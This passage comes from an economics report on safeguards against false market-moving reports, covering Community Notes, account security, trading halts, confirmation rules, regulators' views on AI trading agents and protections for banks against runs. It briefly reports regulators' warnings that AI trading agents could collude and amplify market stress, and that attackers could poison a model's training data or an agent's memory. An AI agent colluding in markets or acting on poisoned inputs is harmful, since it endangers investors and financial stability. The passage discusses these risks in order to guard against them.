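Slowness is the bigger weakness. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, found that a note cut a post's later reposts by about 46%, but its total reposts by only about 12%. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts a post would have received without a note were still to come when the note appeared (0.12 / 0.46 ≈ 0.26). A note will usually come too late for a price swing that lasts half an hour, but it could do more against a bank rumour that circulates for a day or a merger rumour that lasts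 for weeks.

Publishing notes sooner, with fewer ratings, would make them less reliable. A wrong note on a true report would be misinformation, and traders might act on it. The free-speech objection to notes is weaker than the objection to removing or delaying posts, since the original post stays visible and readers can judge it alongside the note.

### Protecting official accounts

Account security can stop false reports from being posted, without anyone having to judge what is true. In January 2024, for example, a hacker posted a false Bitcoin announcement from the SEC's X account after taking over the phone number linked to the account and using it to reset the password. SEC staff had asked X to turn off multi-factor authentication in July 2023 because they had trouble logging in, and they restored it only after the attack.

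A login check that does not depend on a phone number would have made this attack much harder. An agency could also require two employees to approve any post that might move a market. This would slightly delay true announcements, and the agency would need a faster procedure for denying false ones. When hackers took over AP's main account in 2013, one of the first warnings came from an AP writer's personal account. Organisations therefore also need a second channel that investors already know.

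These precautions protect the most trusted sources with little harm to free speech, although they would not have stopped the tariff headline or the soda ash articles, which the account owners posted themselves.

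## Safeguards in markets, banks and trading firms

Account security, platform rules and the threat of a fine won't stop every false report. Other safeguards are meant to limit the damage once people and programs are acting on one. Most of them don't require anyone to judge whether the report is true, which is useful when that takes hours.

### How trading halts work

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading when prices move by more than a set amount. American share markets have two kinds. The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the SEC's investor website, lists the thresholds.

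| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 20% | market closes for the day | market closes for the day |

The 7% halt can happen only once a day. *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a guide from the broker moomoo, explains that if the index recovers and then falls by 7% again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%.

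The other rule covers single shares. The SEC began a trial of single-share halts in June 2010, a month after the Flash Crash, and approved the current system of price bands on 31 May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The system blocks trades in a share at prices too far above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5%, and it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. If the price reaches the limit and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

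### Testing the halts on known hoaxes

Neither rule offers much protection against a false headline about the whole economy. The market-wide rule applies only to falls, so the upward jump of April 2025 could not trigger it. Even a rule that covered rises would not have stopped trading, because the index had opened well below Friday's close and peaked less than 4% above it. The drop that followed was also too small, because the rule measures falls from the previous close. Suppose an index closes at 100, opens the next day at 96, rises to 102 on a rumour and falls back to 96. The last move is a fall of 5.9%, but the index is only 4% below the previous close. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 lowered the index by about 1%, far less than the first threshold of 7%.

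Price bands cover rises as well as falls, but they move with the price. If a share rises steadily, its five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago, so the share has to rise by about 2% a minute to reach a limit 5% above that average. In April 2025 the index rose by about 0.6% a minute. A share rising at that rate would have been only 1.5% above its average.

The bands are better suited to a hoax about one company. In 2008, United Airlines' shares fell from about $12 to $3 in a few minutes, 16 minutes before Bloomberg reported the company's denial. A 5% band would have paused trading almost at once. About four pauses could have taken place before the denial, and four falls of 5% would have taken the price from $11.85 to $9.65. This estimate is rough, because the auctions that reopen trading after a pause could have set lower prices. Even a long halt may not remove the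 error completely. Nasdaq stopped trading in United for over an hour, and the shares still closed 11% down.

Both American rules apply only during regular trading hours. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) adds that derivatives have no market-wide rule of their own, although some derivatives exchanges halt trading when the share market does. A false report on a Saturday could therefore move the price of Bitcoin, or of shares on a platform that trades at weekends, without triggering either rule.

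### Why a halt can make selling worse

The main argument against halts is that investors may sell early to avoid being locked in. Suppose a fund needs cash by the end of the day. Selling now would cost it 1% more than waiting for a calmer moment, but being unable to sell would cost it 10%. If it sees a 5% chance that the market will close for the day, the expected cost of waiting is 0.5%, so it waits. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected cost is 2%, so it sells. Its sale pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives the next fund a reason to sell too, which economists call the *magnet effect*.

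Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that a rule halting trading when prices fall to a threshold can make them more likely to reach it, even if every investor is rational. In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares sell some of them as a halt approaches, because they won't be able to sell during it. The rule also lowers prices and makes them more volatile.

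In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5% in either direction, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5% soon after 1 p.m. When trading resumed, the index took about six minutes to extend its fall to 7%. On Thursday it fell by 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and reached 7% about two minutes after the halt ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

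Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The regulator announced new limits on those sales on the same Thursday, so the calmer trading on Friday doesn't prove that the halts had caused the panic. Chinese shares fell much further later in January without the rule. But prices fell quickly both times trading resumed, as the magnet effect predicts when a further drop of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling that day.

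The current American thresholds are much further apart than China's were. After a 7% fall triggers a halt, the index has to lose another 13 percentage points before the market closes for the day. Market-wide halts are also rare in the United States. According to moomoo, they occurred on 27 October 1997 and on four days in March 2020. In 1997 the thresholds were closer together, and the market behaved much as China's later did. Trading first halted when the Dow Jones index had lost 350 points, about 4.5%. After trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day.

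All four halts in March 2020 were triggered by a 7% fall. On three of those days the index closed lower still, but its fall never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and they had only four halts to study. Still, together with the Chinese evidence, the group's findings suggest that a short halt is fairly safe if investors don't expect a long closure to follow soon.

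Halts in single shares have a different drawback, as they can make it hard to value exchange-traded funds that hold those shares. On 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy hit American markets, there were nearly 1,300 such halts. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and several sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

### Checks inside trading firms

Under the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, American brokers' systems must check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. European rules require similar checks, and also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill switch*, which lets them cancel all their waiting orders at once.

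These rules are meant to prevent failures like the one at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and the firm lost some $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate checks.

A program that buys on a false headline would usually pass the same checks, because its orders are normal in size and priced close to the market, and the firm can pay for them. A kill switch is useful only once somebody has noticed the problem, and it can't reverse completed trades. If many market makers use their kill switches at the same time, liquidity can also fall.

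### The cost of waiting for a second source

A firm could also forbid its programs to trade on a text until a second source confirms it. This would avoid some losses but delay the price's response to true news. In the earlier example, a share is worth 105 if a headline is true and 100 if it is false. If traders respond at once and weigh the headline correctly, the price becomes 100 + 5*q*, where *q* is the probability that the headline is true. If everyone waits, the price stays at 100. The table gives the average size of the pricing error until the truth comes out.

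| Probability that the headline is true | Error if traders respond at once | Error if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 4.5 |

By this measure, waiting makes prices more accurate only when a headline is more likely to be false than true. A sensible rule would therefore require confirmation of headlines from obscure accounts but not from major news agencies. This rule would not have stopped programs from trading on the false post from the AP's hacked account in 2013.

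The second source also has to be independent of the first. In April 2025, a program that waited for Reuters would have acted on the same unconfirmed claim and bought just after prices peaked. A program that traced each claim to its origin would do better but take longer.

Competition discourages firms from waiting for confirmation, because a careful firm buys after faster ones have raised the price. A rule requiring every firm's programs to wait would remove most of this disadvantage, though people reading the news themselves could still trade first. A compromise is to limit how much a program can trade on an unconfirmed report. In the earlier example, $500 million of net buying raised the price by 50 basis points. If firms could trade only a fifth of that amount before confirmation, the rise would be 10 basis points.

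### What the Bank of England has done about AI agents

A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in an April 2026 letter to the committee's chair, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She described existing rules and a large programme of research. In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she went further and asked whether markets might need new safeguards against faulty AI models.

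| Status | Measure |
|---|---|
| In force | rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses; principles from 2023 for managing the risks of banks' models, including AI models |
| In force, but not yet applied to any company by April 2026 | oversight of outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system |
| Under study | simulations of when AI agents herd; scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets; whether agents' goals could include public policy aims |
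| Raised as a question | market-wide limits on AI trading, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches |

The committee had recommended stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. In the letter, Breeden agreed that such tests are valuable, but committed the Bank only to scenario analysis that would feed into its wider stress testing. The simulations, which include Project Logos, may show which features of agents cause herding, but can't by themselves establish that a market-wide kill switch would work.

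The idea gained support during the year, though the Bank of England statements described here were not rules. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported in September that the Bank's governor wanted an AI kill switch before regulation arrived. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity.

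A switch that stopped only AI agents would have to distinguish their orders from everyone else's. It could also stop agents trading against a false report as well as those trading on it. An ordinary trading halt avoids both problems because it stops everyone. Another possible safeguard is human approval of each trade, which Robinhood already makes the default for its customers' agents. In the speech, however, Breeden said it was unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything agents do.

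Most firms still restrict what agents can do on their own. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, of the firms that completed the full version of an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. In November, the Financial Policy Committee judged that agents were still used only to a limited extent in systemically important functions, and wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained more authority.

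### False inputs in the FSB's guidance

The FSB published twelve practices for financial firms that use AI on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them and stresses that they are voluntary. Under the practice on data governance, firms should keep the data their AI uses accurate, reliable, complete and secure.

The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), identifies social media feeds as data that need particular care, partly because some AI systems use them almost in real time. Under the draft, firms should record the origin and authenticity of their data, and may need to investigate public sources before relying on them. The draft also warns of attackers who put false data into a model's training material or an agent's memory, or make small changes to inputs.

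These practices would help against forged documents and unreliable feeds. They are harder to apply to a breaking headline, because a record of its origin, like a provenance label, doesn't show that it is true. The draft's controls on transactions may be more useful in that case, since they limit the damage from a mistake, whatever its cause. They include human approval for trades above a certain value, restricted access to payment systems, and kill switches that can restrict an agent gradually instead of shutting it down.

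### Deposit insurance and faster cash for banks

AI agents could also make bank runs faster. The Financial Policy Committee warned in November that widespread use of agents could speed up deposit movements and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter. An agent that moved its owner's uninsured money after reading a rumour would weaken the protection banks get from inattentive customers.

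Three reforms would make a bank less vulnerable to runs. Their effects are easiest to compare using the earlier example of a bank that owes depositors 100 and holds 10 in cash and 100 in loans, which leaves 10 in capital. If the bank has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 80% of their value.

| Change to the bank | Deposits likely to run at worst | Withdrawals it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
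| Insurance covers 60 of its deposits | 40 | 50 |
| It holds 35 in cash and 75 in loans | 100 | 75 |
| It can borrow 80% of its loans' value from the central bank | 100 | 90 |

Deposit insurance is the simplest of these because it removes most customers' reason to withdraw their money. Britain raised its limit from £85,000 to £120,000 in December 2025. But a moderate increase would do little for a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, whose ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion. Even a limit of $10 million per customer would have covered less than 1% of that money. In 2023 the FDIC compared a higher limit for everyone, unlimited insurance, and a much higher limit for business payment accounts. It preferred the last option, which would protect the money businesses need for wages and suppliers at a lower cost than unlimited insurance.

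Wider deposit insurance also gives customers less reason to care how their bank lends. Congress raised the American limit from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980. Over the next decade, many insolvent savings institutions used insured deposits to make risky loans, and their failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion. High interest rates and weak supervision also contributed, but the episode shows why supervisors have to be stricter when depositors no longer need to be careful.

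Liquidity rules require banks to hold more cash or assets that they can sell easily. Under the main international rule, large banks must hold enough to get through 30 days of stress. They typically have to assume that customers will withdraw up to 5% of stable insured household deposits and 40% of many companies' uninsured deposits. If the example bank has 60 in these insured deposits and 40 in these uninsured ones, it needs 3 + 16 = 19 in liquid assets. Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in a day, and customers asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. If banks had to assume that 80% of uninsured deposits could leave, the example bank would need 3 + 32 = 35.

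Holding another 16 in cash would make the bank safer but, if loans earn two percentage points more than cash, would reduce its yearly profit by 0.32, or 3.2% of its capital. In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises American national banks, suggested a narrower change, a separate requirement to cover five days of severe withdrawals.

Of the safeguards in the table, central-bank lending protects a bank most because the bank doesn't have to sell anything at a loss. It works only if the bank has pledged its loans in advance. When the run on Silicon Valley Bank began, the bank had pledged only about $5 billion of assets to the Federal Reserve and could not pledge more in time. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and economists, recommended in 2024 that banks pledge enough to cover all the money that could be withdrawn quickly.

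The lending would also have to be available whenever customers can move their money. If a rumour spreads on a Saturday and customers can make instant transfers, a bank can't wait until Monday for a loan. But closing large-payment systems at weekends gives authorities time to respond. American authorities used the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank's failure to arrange the guarantee that stopped other runs. Banks may also be reluctant to borrow, because an accurate report that a bank has asked the central bank for money can frighten depositors more than a false rumour.

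Monitoring social media could give banks time to arrange such loans, but most alarms would be false. Suppose a program monitors 1,000 banks for 250 working days, detects 18 of the 20 runs that occur, and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of the other bank-days. It would produce about 2,500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable if banks respond by quietly checking their cash and collateral, but not if they issue a public denial each time.

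### When the alarming report is true

Trading halts, liquid assets and central-bank loans can help whether a report is true or false. A halt gives investors time to assess accurate bad news, and a solvent bank needs cash to survive a run whatever started it. Insurance also protects customers in both cases, although it can keep a badly run bank in business longer. Monitoring is useful if it alerts supervisors to a real problem. Waiting for a second source, however, helps almost only when a report is false, and its main drawback is that it delays the response to true reports.

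Loans from the central bank can do harm if a bank really is insolvent, as reported. Suppose the example bank's loans are really worth 85, so its assets are worth 95 and it owes depositors 100. If depositors shared the loss equally, each would lose 5%. If the central bank lends it 80% of the loans' value, or 68, the bank can pay 78 to the depositors who leave first. After the central bank takes back its 68, only 17 remains for the other depositors, who are owed 22. They lose about 23%, unless insurance covers them.

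In that case supervisors should close the bank or find a buyer before it borrows more. Requiring more capital in advance would make a closure less likely. If the bank had started with capital of 20 instead of 10, the same loss of 15 on its loans would have left it solvent, and the alarming report would have been false.
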